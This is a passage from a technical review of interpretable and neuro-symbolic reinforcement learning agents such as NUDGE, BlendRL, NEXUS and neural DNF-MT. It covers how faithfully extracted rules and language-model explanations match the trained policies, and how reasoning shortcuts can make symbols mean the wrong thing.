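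Every step of this calculation is smooth, so training can work out how a small change in any weight would alter the action probabilities. A separate neural network, the critic, estimates the return v(s) from each state. After each action NUDGE computes

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

and changes the weights in proportion to δ. If the critic expected 2, the agent received a reward of 1 and the critic now expects 1.5, then with γ at 0.99 δ is 0.485. The action turned out better than expected, so the rules that favoured it gain weight.

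The number that NUDGE prints beside each rule is the rule's share of a slot, which is divided among several candidate rules. An operator could easily misread these numbers, for example by taking the 0.574 beside the jumping rule in GetOut as the probability of a jump. The rule for going right to get the key has a share of 0.291, so the other 71% of its slot is spread over nine other candidates. In the treasure game Loot, one printed rule has a share of 0.995 and so makes up nearly all of its slot.

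Rule names can also mislead. Delfosse and colleagues added purposes such as "to get the key" by hand to make the rules clearer. In 3Fishes, the agent should eat smaller fish and dodge bigger ones. Yet the rule named "right to eat" requires the agent to be bigger than the other fish, while "up to eat" requires the other fish to be bigger. At least one of those names must be misleading, and an operator who read only the names would miss it.

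### What NUDGE achieved

NUDGE did better on 3Fishes than a purely neural agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. It also varied less between runs on GetOut and learned faster on Loot, where it trained for 800,000 steps while the neural agent needed 5 million. The 800,000 steps don't include training the neural network that guided NUDGE's search for rules, so the comparison understates how much training NUDGE needed.

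Setting every learned weight to 1 while keeping the same rules cut the return on Loot from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play. An operator therefore has to read the weights as well as the rules to understand the policy.

NUDGE's rules also carried over better to altered games. Without further training, NUDGE scored 3.60 on a larger version of GetOut with five enemies, and the neural agent scored −20.88. In a version of Loot with different chest colours, NUDGE scored 5.63 and the neural agent 0.83. Rules about keys and doors don't refer to the size of the map, so it makes sense that they still work after such changes.

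On the Atari games Asterix and Freeway, NUDGE scored 6,259 and 21.4, better than a deep Q-learning agent on Asterix and about the same on Freeway. An expert supplied the rules for both games and training only weighted them, so the scores are not evidence that NUDGE can find rules for Atari by itself.

NUDGE needs a lot of human preparation even when it searches for its own rules. For GetOut, people provided the positions of the objects, six predicates, a function that converts a distance into a truth value for "close by", and limits on how often each predicate may appear in a rule. They also wrote the general rules from which the search starts. NUDGE can't express a solution that depends on a property nobody has made into a predicate. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions could discover predicates automatically.

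### Mixing rules with a neural policy

Some skills are hard to put into rules. A person can easily explain when to look for a ladder, but not exactly how to line up a punch. BlendRL therefore runs two policies side by side. The logic policy reasons about objects with weighted rules, and the neural policy looks at the pixels. The probability of each action is a weighted average of the two:

π(a) = β · π_neural(a) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a)

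Another set of weighted rules determines β from the situation. In Kangaroo, the player climbs towards a captive joey while monkeys attack. One rule favours the neural policy when a monkey is close, and another favours the logic policy when nothing is around.

Suppose a monkey is close and β is 0.8. The neural policy gives punching a probability of 0.7 and climbing 0.1, while the logic policy gives punching 0 and climbing 0.6. The agent punches with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and climbs with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The operator can trace a punch to the neural policy but can't see why that policy gave punching a high probability. If the agent climbs, the operator can't attribute the action to either policy alone, because the neural policy contributed two fifths of the probability and the logic policy three fifths.

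The training method includes a term that discourages values of β near 0 or 1, so that the agent doesn't abandon one of its policies. This helps with learning, but it also means that more actions come from a mix of the two. Shindo and colleagues mention that a strict switch could replace the average, using the neural policy whenever β is above 0.5. An operator would then at least know which policy had acted.

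BlendRL can also explain its actions in prose, but these explanations may make the actions seem more traceable than they are. A language model receives a description of the game, the facts from the logic policy and the action taken, and writes a reason for the action. The prompt includes nothing from the neural policy, so the language model could write a fluent explanation from the logical facts even if the neural policy had chosen the action.

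The use of readable rules to set β did not harm performance. Agents that set it with rules earned about twice as much on Kangaroo and Seaquest as agents that set it with a neural network. The final scores of the full system were well above those of the agents that relied on rules alone:

| Game | Neural agent (PPO) | NLRL | NUDGE | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 3,034 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
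| Seaquest | 837 | 75 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 29 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

NUDGE was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Shindo and colleagues left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of the rules to see whether the neural policy could make up for missing knowledge, and they gave NUDGE the same incomplete rules. NUDGE therefore scored its 64 points in Seaquest, a shooting game, without any rule for shooting. The table is good evidence that a neural policy can fill gaps in a rule set, but it doesn't show how well a complete rule set would do.

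Emunds and colleagues later printed a NUDGE policy for Seaquest with 16 rules, including rules for aiming and firing, and reported a score of only 47. So the missing rules may not have been the main problem, and aiming may be a poor fit for rules of this kind.

The Kangaroo score of 12,619 appears to come from a modified version of the game. The settings that Shindo and colleagues list for Kangaroo remove the falling coconuts and repeat the first stage, while the human score presumably comes from the standard game. When Emunds and colleagues ran BlendRL on their own re-implementation of the Atari games, it scored 1,956 on Kangaroo and 2,139 on Seaquest, with a standard deviation of 1,636 on Seaquest. It still beat NUDGE on both games, but by a much smaller margin on Kangaroo.

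### Where BlendRL's rules come from

The prompts used for BlendRL show that GPT-4o made a modest contribution to its rules, though Shindo and colleagues describe the rules as the model's product and say this spares the user from having to find an expert. For Kangaroo, the researchers explained in plain English that the player should climb when it is on a ladder on the player's own floor, and GPT-4o translated this into logical notation. It also wrote the code that computes each predicate. It never produced a valid rule set in ten attempts per game without example rules to imitate, but it succeeded every time when given three examples, even poor ones. A person therefore still has to know the rules, but not how to write them in logic.

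The agent then learns weights for these rules from reward, and sometimes the weights end up nearly equal. In Seaquest, the final weights on all six action rules lie between 0.21 and 0.24, so an operator can learn almost nothing from them about which rule matters most. The weights for Donkey Kong are more informative: 0.88 for climbing a ladder, 0.47 for moving right to reach one and 0.18 for moving left.

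BlendRL also introduced a way to store rules that saves memory for rule-based agents in general. Once the program has filled in every variable, NUDGE's memory use grows with the number of rules multiplied by the number of facts. BlendRL stores the rules as a graph, so its memory use grows only with their sum. This allowed more than 500 copies of Seaquest to run in parallel on the same graphics processor, compared with about 100 for NUDGE.

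### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Neural DNF-MT (2025) returns to putting weights inside the rules and aims for an exact translation into logic. In NEXUS, a 2026 system by Emunds and colleagues, the rules choose among neural skills instead of single actions.

NEXUS trains all its skills at the same time. Each skill has its own reward, such as one for rescuing divers, and learns from everything the agent does, even while another skill controls the agent. In the version where only one rule can apply at a time, reward does not change the rules, which the language model drafted and the researchers corrected.

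The rules are much shorter as a result. For Seaquest, NEXUS has four rules with four conditions in total, whereas the NUDGE policy has 16 rules with 46 conditions. Emunds and colleagues estimate that a decision takes 3 checks on average in NEXUS and 23.56 in NUDGE. For NUDGE, they assume that someone goes through the rules in order and stops at the first that applies, which isn't how NUDGE combines them. More importantly, the NEXUS count excludes everything inside the neural skills. NEXUS is easier to read mostly because its rules no longer describe how the agent moves or fires.

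On performance, NEXUS does not clearly surpass the older systems. These are the results from the researchers' own runs:

| System | Seaquest score | Divers rescued | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |
| NEXUS, one rule at a time | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, several rules at once | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |

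NEXUS and BlendRL score about the same on Seaquest, but both older systems outperform NEXUS on Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute part of the older systems' success to extensive hand-written logic, which NEXUS was designed to avoid. NEXUS's Seaquest scores were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 173 points for its one-rule version, about a tenth of BlendRL's.

In the version that allows several rules at once, the Q-function often chooses skills that a reader of the rules might not expect. In Seaquest, the rule for collecting divers made that skill available in many states, but the agent used it in only about 30% of them. It used the surfacing skill in about 70% of the states that allowed it. Replacing the learned choice with a random one noticeably reduced performance in both games. Much of the agent's competence therefore depends on how the Q-function chooses between skills,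 which the rules don't describe.

### What people write and what the agent learns

These systems all combine human knowledge with learning, but they divide the work differently.

| System | Supplied by people or a language model | Learned from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text-game agent (2021) | Parser, 13 facts and their negations, word classes, layout of gates | Which conditions go into each rule |
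| NLRL (2019) | Predicates and rule templates | Weights on all rules that fit the templates |
| NUDGE (2023) | Objects, predicates, limits on their use, starting rules | Weights on rules chosen with the help of a trained network |
| BlendRL (2024) | Objects, predicates, complete rules | Weights on the rules, the blend and a neural policy |
| NEXUS (2026), one rule at a time | Objects, complete rules, a reward for each skill | The neural skills |

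The agents that handle more complicated games generally learn less of their rules. In Coin-Collector, the agent learned the rules' conditions themselves from reward, which was feasible with 13 well-chosen facts and a solution that fits on two lines. NUDGE needed a neural network to narrow down the possible rules, and it also needed an expert to reach its Atari scores. BlendRL and NEXUS start with complete rules and mostly learn when to follow them and how to act in situations the rules don't cover, so their scores don't show that agents can now learn readable rules for Atari games.

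When the rules are supplied complete, their conditions stay the same throughout training, so an operator who understands them only has to follow the weights. Supplying complete rules should also make edits more durable. If an operator deleted a rule from BlendRL halfway through training, the agent could not write it again, because it can only adjust the weights on the rules it has, whereas the text-game agent could learn the rule again. But BlendRL's neural policy could still learn the same behavior from the same reward, and the readable rules would not show it. None of these experiments tested an edit during training.

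## Fidelity measurements: whether the displayed rules match the agent

Printed rules such as the text-game agent's can leave out part of what drives the agent, so an operator needs to know how often the agent would deviate from them. The direct measure of fidelity is the share of sampled states in which the agent takes the action the rules recommend.

Researchers compare the rewards earned by the rules and the network more often than they measure fidelity. Two policies can earn the same reward with different actions, and rules that earn more than the network they came from must differ from it somewhere. Rules that lose little reward are good enough to replace the network, but they may still explain it poorly.

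### How a neural DNF-MT node works

In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo train a network that software can afterwards translate into a logic program. Truth runs from −1 for false to 1 for true, and each node computes

ŷ = tanh( Σ wᵢxᵢ + β ), with β = δ ( max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ| )

The xᵢ are the inputs and the wᵢ are their weights. The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1 with the same sign. A positive output counts as true and anything else as false. A negative weight acts as a NOT. In the Logical Neural Network, training can adjust β separately, but here β follows from the weights. The node is an AND when δ is 1 and an OR when δ is −1.

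For a node with two weights of 6, the largest weight is 6 and the sum is 12, so the bracketed term is 6 − 12 = −6. This gives β = −6 for an AND and β = 6 for an OR.

| Inputs | Σ wᵢxᵢ | Total for AND | Total for OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| One true, one false | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Both false | −12 | −18 | −6 |

The AND total is positive only when both inputs are true, and the OR total is negative only when both are false. Since tanh(6) is about 0.99999, the outputs are practically 1 or −1.

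A layer of AND nodes feeds a layer of OR nodes, one for each action, so every action has a condition in disjunctive normal form. Because several conditions could be true at once but the agent can take only one action, the network also turns the OR totals into action probabilities with a softmax, a step called mutex-tanh (hence "MT"). Each OR node therefore has a probability, which the agent uses to choose actions during training, and a true-or-false value, which goes into the program if the policy is deterministic. The program can match the agent only if these two agree.

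### Pushing values towards true or false

The agent learns with PPO, and the researchers add four penalties to make the trained network easier to translate into rules. The first two apply to AND outputs, and to any predicates the network invents from raw observations, when their values are far from both −1 and 1. The third is |w(6 − |w|)| for each weight w going into an OR node, which is zero when w is 0, 6 or −6. The fourth penalises differences between an action's probability and the true-or-false value of its OR node. If the agent gives one action a probability near 1, this penalty pushes that action's node towards true and all the others towards false.

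Several of these penalties were weak or switched off. In Door Corridor, one of the test tasks, the penalties on OR weights and AND outputs had a coefficient of 0. In Blackjack, the coefficient on OR weights was one millionth. The researchers had reason to keep the penalties low, because they found that such penalties make training less likely to reach a good solution. But as a result, little pushed the weights towards the values that the translation needs.

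An operator also can't read the weights as logic early in training. The size of δ starts at 0.1 and grows to 1, because the network may learn no rules if its nodes are strictly logical from the start. Suppose an AND node has three weights of 6, and one of its three conditions is false. The weighted sum is 6. With δ at 1, β is −12 and the total is −6, so the node is false, as it should be. With δ at 0.1, β is −1.2 and the total is 4.8, so any two true conditions are enough to make the node true.

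With the Door Corridor settings, δ reaches 1 about halfway through training. Anyone who displayed the rules before then, perhaps to edit them, would see ANDs that don't yet behave as ANDs. The researchers extract rules only after training, so the problem doesn't affect their results.

### From weights to a program

The translation begins with pruning. Software tries deleting each connection in turn and leaves it out if the deletion makes no difference. For a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, this means the agent still follows the same path. For a stochastic policy, which draws its actions from probabilities, it means no probability in any state changes by more than 0.001. The software repeats the process until a complete pass deletes nothing.

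The software then thresholds the weights. It picks a cut-off τ, changes every weight with a magnitude of at least τ to 6 or −6, and sets the rest to 0. It also replaces tanh with a step function that outputs exactly −1 or 1. For a deterministic policy, it applies the same cut-off to both layers. For a stochastic policy, it thresholds only the AND layer and leaves the action probabilities graded.

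After another round of pruning, each AND node becomes a rule. A weight of 6 adds a condition, a weight of −6 adds a negated condition, and a weight of 0 adds nothing.

One test task is a short corridor where the controls are reversed on one square. When the agent can see which square it is on, the whole extracted program is "go left if in square 1" and "go right if not in square 1". When the agent sees only the walls beside it, it can't recognise the reversed square, so the best it can do is choose each direction with some probability. The extracted rule for squares with no walls beside them is to go left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419.

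### The equivalence proof and its limits

The researchers prove that the thresholded network and the extracted program always agree. In a thresholded AND node, every weight that matters is 6 or −6 and every input is −1 or 1, so the node's total is

6(1 − 2k)

where k is the number of conditions that fail. If none fails, the total is 6 and both the node and the rule are true. If one or more fail, the total is −6 or lower and both are false. The argument also runs backwards, from a rule to a node, which is what allows someone to edit the program and load it back into the network. The researchers write out the proof for AND nodes and note that the one for OR nodes is similar.

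This two-way translation holds only for deterministic policies and doesn't cover invented predicates. A more serious limit for an operator is that the proof compares the program with the network after thresholding. The network learned from reward before thresholding, and thresholding isn't guaranteed to preserve its behavior.

### How rounding changes a rule

Rounding causes errors because a trained AND node, unlike a logical AND, can be true when some of its conditions fail. With δ at 1 and inputs of −1 or 1, the node's total equals its largest weight minus twice the combined weight of the failed conditions, so the node stays true as long as their combined weight is less than half of the largest weight.

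In an example from the appendix of *Neural DNF-MT*, a node has weights of 3, 1 and 1 for conditions A, B and C. If only B fails, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and the node is still true. If B and C both fail, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the node is false. The node has learned "A, and at least one of B and C". No cut-off on the weights reproduces this rule, because a cut-off of 1 or below gives "A AND B AND C", which is too strict, and one between 1 and 3 gives "A" alone, which is too lenient.

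The researchers could have built β from the smallest weight instead of the largest, which would make the node in this example false as soon as one condition fails. They found that networks built this way are harder to train.

In one Door Corridor run, such errors made the whole policy fail. In the state where it failed, the value of action 3 depends on AND nodes 7, 9 and 11.

| | Node 7 | Node 9 | Node 11 | β | Total | Output |
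|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before thresholding | 1.29 × (−0.51) | 0.76 × 0.92 | 4.33 × (−0.78) | 2.05 | −1.29 | −0.86 |
| After thresholding | 6 × (−1) | 6 × 1 | 6 × (−1) | 12 | 6 | 1.00 |

Action 3 goes from clearly false to clearly true. Action 1 stays true, so the thresholded network outputs two actions at once, turning right and toggling a door.

Action 3 became true because the OR weights were rounded. Rounding only the AND outputs to −1 or 1 would have given a total of −2.81, and the action would have stayed false. In the trained network, node 9 had a weight of 0.76, compared with 4.33 for node 11, so it was far too weak to trigger the action alone. Rounding the weights made all three nodes equally strong, so one true node was enough to trigger the action.

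### How much performance the translation cost

The table compares average returns before and after translation. In the tasks with stochastic policies, both versions draw their actions from their probabilities.

| Task | Trained network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Three corridors, position visible | −3.00, −4.00, −4.00 | −3.00, −4.00, −4.00 |
| Short corridor, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.61 |
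| Five-square corridor, only walls visible | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| Eleven-square corridor, only walls visible | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door Corridor | −8.00 | −8.00 |

For the stochastic tasks, the scores for extracted rules come from the thresholded network because the extracted programs run very slowly. These programs are in ProbLog, a language for rules with probabilities. A game of Blackjack took about two seconds with the program and less than a millisecond with the network, and a single Taxi episode with the program had not finished after 30 minutes. The researchers consider the substitution acceptable because the program's action probabilities match the network's to three decimal places.

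In Blackjack, translating the trained network into rules lowered the win rate from 42.17% to 40.79%. *Neural DNF-MT* also reports how often each version's preferred action differed from that of a textbook policy, which was in 20.66% of states for the network and 27.92% for the rules. These figures don't measure fidelity directly, but they imply that the translation changed the preferred action in at least 7% of states on average. The true share could be much higher, since some changes may have moved the agent closer to the textbook. One of the Blackjack programs has 37 rules for its AND nodes and 201 further lines of probabilities, so the operator loses some accuracy and still gets a program that is hard to read.

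Taxi was harder. The agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, but its only input is one number that encodes the positions of everything. The researchers could not find settings that let neural DNF-MT learn this from reward, so they trained an ordinary network first and had neural DNF-MT copy it. After translation, the rules scored lower than the network that always takes its most probable action, which scored 7.93, and the researchers report this as a drop in performance. The rules scored slightly higher than the network that draws actions from its probabilities, though their results varied far more between runs.

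The averages don't show that the translated agents failed completely from some starting positions. On average, an agent had 3.3 starting positions, out of 300 possible ones, from which it never finished within 200 steps, even when it always took the most probable action. A taxi that drives around until time runs out scores −200, so failing from 1% of starts would lower the average return by about 2. An operator would not find the cause easily, because some of the extracted Taxi rules consist of more than a hundred negated state numbers.

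Door Corridor, in which the agent turns right and then opens and passes three doors, gave the best results. Of 32 training runs, 26 solved the task, and 25 of those produced a valid program, one that recommended exactly one action at every step and reached the end. The other successful run was the one with two simultaneous actions. In this task the researchers ran the programs themselves, and all 25 finished in eight steps, the minimum. But the corridor never changes, so an agent that acts correctly meets only eight situations, and pruning checks only that the agent follows the same path. The result is no evidence that the program and the trained network would agree in any other situation.

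### Splitting a node instead of rounding it

Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, replace the rounding of AND nodes with a method that splits each node into several rules. The software looks for sets of minor conditions that can fail together without making the node false. For each of the largest such sets, it writes a rule that leaves those conditions out. For the node with weights of 3, 1 and 1, this gives "A AND B" and "A AND C", which together match the node exactly. The researchers prove that the method gives an exact match for any AND node whose inputs are strictly true or false.

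The tests covered ten classification datasets and measured the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On a dataset of mushrooms, thresholding lowered the score by 0.316 and splitting lowered it by 0.029. On a dataset about the cell cycle of budding yeast, the losses were 0.159 and 0.007. Splitting lowered the score less than thresholding on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was the forest dataset Covertype, where a neural network supplied the predicates, so the proof offers no guarantee.

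These scores also measure how well each classifier matches the correct answers, not how well the two match each other. On a small breast-cancer dataset, the rules averaged 0.765 and the network 0.718, so the rules can't have been an exact copy of the network, even though they were at least as useful.

Splitting would not have fixed the failed Door Corridor run. Each AND node behind action 3 had only one condition, so there was nothing to split, and the error came from the OR weights. Baugh and colleagues still threshold the OR layer, because its inputs are often between true and false. When they tried splitting OR nodes too, the results were worse than with thresholding. Splitting time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a node, which would be a problem for rules as long as those in Taxi. Baugh and colleagues did not test any agent that acts in an environment.

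### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation, or making a readable copy of a finished network, can be as simple as recording what the network does and fitting a decision tree to the recording. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state that the network never visited, for which the recording contains no example.

An older method called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree play. In each round, the current tree chooses the actions, the software looks up what the network would have done in every state the tree reached, and the next tree trains on everything collected so far. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. As Kohler and colleagues describe it, the weight of a state is

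average of Q(s, a) over all actions − lowest Q(s, a)

If three actions have Q-values of 1, 1 and 0.9, the weight is about 0.07, and a mistake by the tree in that state does little harm. If the values are 1, 0 and −1, the weight is 1.

Kohler and colleagues object that VIPER's trees grow too large for a person to work through, so they designed INTERPRETER (2024) to produce small ones. It first removes features that never change, such as the position of a ladder. In Seaquest, this reduces the description of the game from 172 numbers to 54. INTERPRETER then adds the difference between every pair of remaining numbers, so that a single test can check whether the paddle is above the ball. Removing the constant features first cuts the number of pairs in Seaquest from 14,706 to 1,431. Without this step, the computer ran out of memory on some games.

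INTERPRETER then runs ten rounds of imitation with 10,000 steps each, fitting a tree with a fixed maximum number of leaves in each round. It keeps the tree that performs best in the game and converts it into a Python program of nested if-else statements. The process takes a few minutes. The trees did equally well without VIPER's weighting.

Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games, but no tree of up to 64 nodes matched it on Tennis. Trees without tests on differences scored far below the network. On simulated robots, the trees did as well as the networks on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control the two-legged Walker2d or the one-legged Hopper.

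These results are reward comparisons, and INTERPRETER also selects its final tree by reward rather than by agreement with the network. On Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, trees with as few as 16 nodes scored higher than the networks they imitated. The higher scores make the trees attractive as replacements, but they also mean that the trees weren't faithful copies, so an operator shouldn't use them to explain what the networks were doing.

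A program can reproduce every action of the policy it copies and still use different rules. In a farming simulation, INTERPRETER produced a program that matched every action of a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert's rule applies fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, while the program tests quantities such as nitrogen minus grain weight. The two agree because these quantities and the number of days since planting change together as the simulated crop grows. A drought, for example, might alter that relationship, and the program could then apply fertiliser on the wrong day.

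The same problem affects the Pong shortcut. A tree can imitate the network almost equally well using either the ball or the opponent's paddle, so a distilled tree that relies on the opponent doesn't show that the network does too. The only way to find out is to test the network in a modified game, such as LazyEnemy.

### Running the program itself

If the extracted program chooses the actions, there is no need to check whether it matches the network, because the displayed rules produce the behavior. The loss of performance remains, however. The Blackjack rules win less often than the network did, and a tree that can't keep Hopper upright is no use as a controller.

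Whether it is practical to run the program itself can depend on speed. INTERPRETER's Python programs took 79 microseconds on average to choose an action, compared with 466 for the neural networks. ProbLog programs are much too slow. For deterministic policies, the thresholded network can be run instead, since it is equivalent to the program by the equivalence proof.

A team can also do without a neural policy. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) describes ProRL, a system that searches directly for a program to schedule jobs on factory machines. ProRL makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each new version by trial, and keeps whichever version produces the best schedules. The program chooses among standard factory rules, such as doing the shortest operation next. Operators read the same program that makes the decisions, so there is no need to measure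 how closely it matches a network. Hu and colleagues report better schedules than both the standard rules and neural methods, even with only 100 training episodes.

A faithful program can still be hard to follow. One that ProRL found begins with the test

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations available, and LD, JD and ST measure how evenly work and time are spread. If all five are 0.5, the sum is 0.235, and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, the sum drops to −0.133, and a second test of the same kind sends the program to the job with the fewest operations left. The operator can check this with a calculator but would struggle to predict it. Deeper programs can come closer to the best possible policy, as Hu and colleagues prove, but they contain more of these tests.

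### Explanations written by a language model

Operators who aren't programmers may prefer an explanation in ordinary language. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, a system that uses GPT-4 to write one. While a neural policy plays and learns from reward, INSIGHT fits a set of equations to reproduce the policy's action probabilities from the positions of objects on the screen. The finished agent uses the equations to choose its actions, and it roughly matched a purely neural agent on all nine Atari games tested.

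The equations therefore drive the agent, but almost nobody could read them. In a Pong policy that Kohler and colleagues reprint, one intermediate step is the square of a sum of more than 20 terms. GPT-4 receives the equations, a description of the game, the variable names and the effects of the actions. To explain a particular decision, it also receives the current positions, the chosen action and the gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each position would affect that action's probability.

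At first, GPT-4 gave vague answers that said little more than that the policy was complex. Luo and colleagues got more specific explanations by making it work through the equations in steps and by giving it rules, such as keeping explanations rooted in the policy's expressions. They say the rules brought the explanations closer to the policy's actual behavior in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures and leave quantitative evaluation to future work.

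Kohler and colleagues suspect that such explanations come mostly from what the language model learned about the game in training. The suspicion is reasonable, because GPT-4's training data covers Pong, and a prompt that names the ball and the paddles lets it write a plausible account of good play without using the equations.

The published Pong example is some evidence against this. GPT-4 wrote that the decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball. People wouldn't normally describe playing Pong that way, and it fits the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found in other agents. However, the prompt included the gradients, so GPT-4 could have reached this conclusion by picking out the largest numbers. It would then have summarized the gradients correctly without showing that it can follow the equations.

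Its account of the equations themselves was less well supported. According to that account, the agent becomes less likely to move up when its own paddle is rising. Luo and colleagues point out that one intermediate quantity supports this, but the effect of another is hard to determine.

A better test would keep the game the same and change the policy, for example by swapping the coefficients of the ball and the opponent, then check whether a new explanation changes accordingly. Giving the variables meaningless names would show how much the model relies on prior information about Pong. A reader could also try to predict the agent's next actions from the explanation alone, and the number of correct predictions would give a fidelity score like the one for rules.

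An explanation can follow the equations exactly and still be wrong about the game. In the same Pong example, GPT-4 described the ball's movement correctly but not the paddle's. Luo and colleagues think this may have happened because the positions GPT-4 received were estimates from the agent's vision network and fluctuated from frame to frame.

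## Theory and tests of whether the symbols mean what they say

INSIGHT's explanation of Pong may have described the paddle's movement wrongly because the positions it received were unreliable. Rules have the same weakness. A predicate's name doesn't affect what the agent computes, so an agent can follow "go right if left of a ladder" exactly and still walk the wrong way if the program's test for "left of a ladder" is wrong.

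### Where predicates come from

In most neuro-symbolic agents, a person or a language model writes each predicate as a small piece of code. A text game needs a parser, and BlendRL needs functions that turn object positions into truth values. Rößler (2025) explains in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* that even simple functions are hard to get right. In Kangaroo, the player has to overlap a ladder to climb it, but a programmer can find the exact region only by trial and error. A function that tests whether a missile is dangerous should allow for the missile's speed, path and size, which differ from game to game.

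The same words can also need different tests in different games. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) compares "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, a player who is left of a ladder must also be on the ladder's floor. In Seaquest, the submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the skier's position matters relative to the midpoint between two flags, not relative to a single flag.

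Predicates also depend on the program detecting the objects. If a detector misses the nearest ladder, "left of a ladder" may still be true of a more distant one, and the agent will head for that one instead. Rößler's agents and GRAIL avoid the problem by reading object positions from the game's memory, so their results don't show how well rules cope with detection errors. A robot or a car has no such memory to read. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that object detectors can add noise to learning, and that large pretrained models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

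Sometimes the predicate that the agent needs is missing. In Seaquest, the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and Rößler's rules include going up when oxygen is low. If the designer had supplied only the positions of the submarine, divers and enemies, the rules would have to recommend the same action for the same positions, whether the tank was full or nearly empty. Changing the weights couldn't fix this. BlendRL's neural policy might still learn to surface, but the rules wouldn't show it.

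A network can also invent predicates from raw observations, as neural DNF-MT does in some tasks. Someone then has to label each predicate, usually by comparing its output with examples whose true content is known. Marconato and colleagues point out that this works only if the learned concepts match the real ones apart from their order or coding. If the network has merged two real concepts into one, no label will be right. A system that learns both its rules and its predicates can get either or both wrong and still give correct outputs. Labelled examples can make its predicates accurate and still leave its rules wrong.

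### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a system reaches correct outputs that comply with its rules but assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts. Let g be the list of concepts that are really true or false in a scene, and let α be the mapping from that list to the one the network reports. The rule β turns a list of concepts into an output. In the simplest case, α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one list and yet

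β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

The network must also be flexible enough to learn α. The condition does not cover lists that never occur in training, so a network can be right about every training scene and wrong about a new combination. The theory assumes that the true concepts contain all the information needed for the correct output, so it does not apply to cases like the missing oxygen level.

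Suppose a vehicle's rule is to stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Its network has swapped the two concepts, so "pedestrian" is true when there is a red light and "red light" is true when there is a pedestrian. An operator then deletes the red-light condition, perhaps to adapt the vehicle for emergency work, and leaves "stop if pedestrian".

| What is in the scene | Swapped "pedestrian" | Swapped "red light" | Action before the edit, swapped or not | Correct network after the edit | Swapped network after the edit |
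|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | false | true | stop | stop | **go** |
| Red light only | true | false | stop | go | **stop** |
| Both | true | true | stop | stop | stop |
| Neither | false | false | go | go | go |

Before the edit, the swap doesn't change any action, so the vehicle meets the same situations and earns the same reward as one with correct concepts, however the designer defines the reward. More data wouldn't help tell the two apart, because the table already covers every combination. After the operator deletes the condition named "red light", the swapped vehicle no longer responds to a pedestrian unless there is also a red light, and it still stops at every red light.

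A formal proof wouldn't reveal the error if it relied on the same network. The swapped vehicle always stops when its predicate "pedestrian" is true, so a proof of that property would succeed.

The swap is one of many shortcuts in this example. Only the list with both concepts false leads to "go", so the empty scene must keep its list. Each of the other three scenes can take any of the three lists that lead to "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that preserve every action. Of these, 26 are wrong, including one that marks a red light as present whenever there is any reason to stop.

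### Remedies and their costs

The number of shortcuts falls if the rules are stricter, the training scenes are more varied, the training objective constrains the concepts more, or the network can represent fewer mappings. For example, with two bits and a rule that is true when they differ, 15 wrong mappings still give the correct answer for every input. If the same small network must process each bit separately, the only wrong mapping left is the one that flips both bits.

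Marconato and colleagues review about ten remedies. The table applies six of them to the swapped vehicle.

| Remedy | Effect on the swap | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label pedestrians and red lights in the training scenes | Removes it | Expensive, and in the worst case people must label every combination of concepts |
| Add the constraint that a light is never both red and green | Removes it if the training scenes include pedestrians at green lights | Takes expertise, and many tasks have no suitable constraint |
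| Train on a second task where the two concepts require different actions | Removes it | Requires feedback on both tasks |
| Anchor each concept to a few labelled examples | Removes it if pedestrians and lights form separate clusters in the network | Needs few labels but works poorly when concepts are entangled |
| Make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts | None, because a swap loses no information | Requires an extra network and is impractical for street scenes |
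| Train several networks and encourage them to find different shortcuts | Doesn't remove it, but shows that both concepts are uncertain | Takes 5 to 10 networks |

A second task has to be chosen carefully to rule out shortcuts. In a small example, a network learns to read handwritten digits from the sums of two pairs, but several wrong readings also give the right sums. Adding the task of identifying the larger digit still leaves a shortcut, while adding the task of computing the product leaves none.

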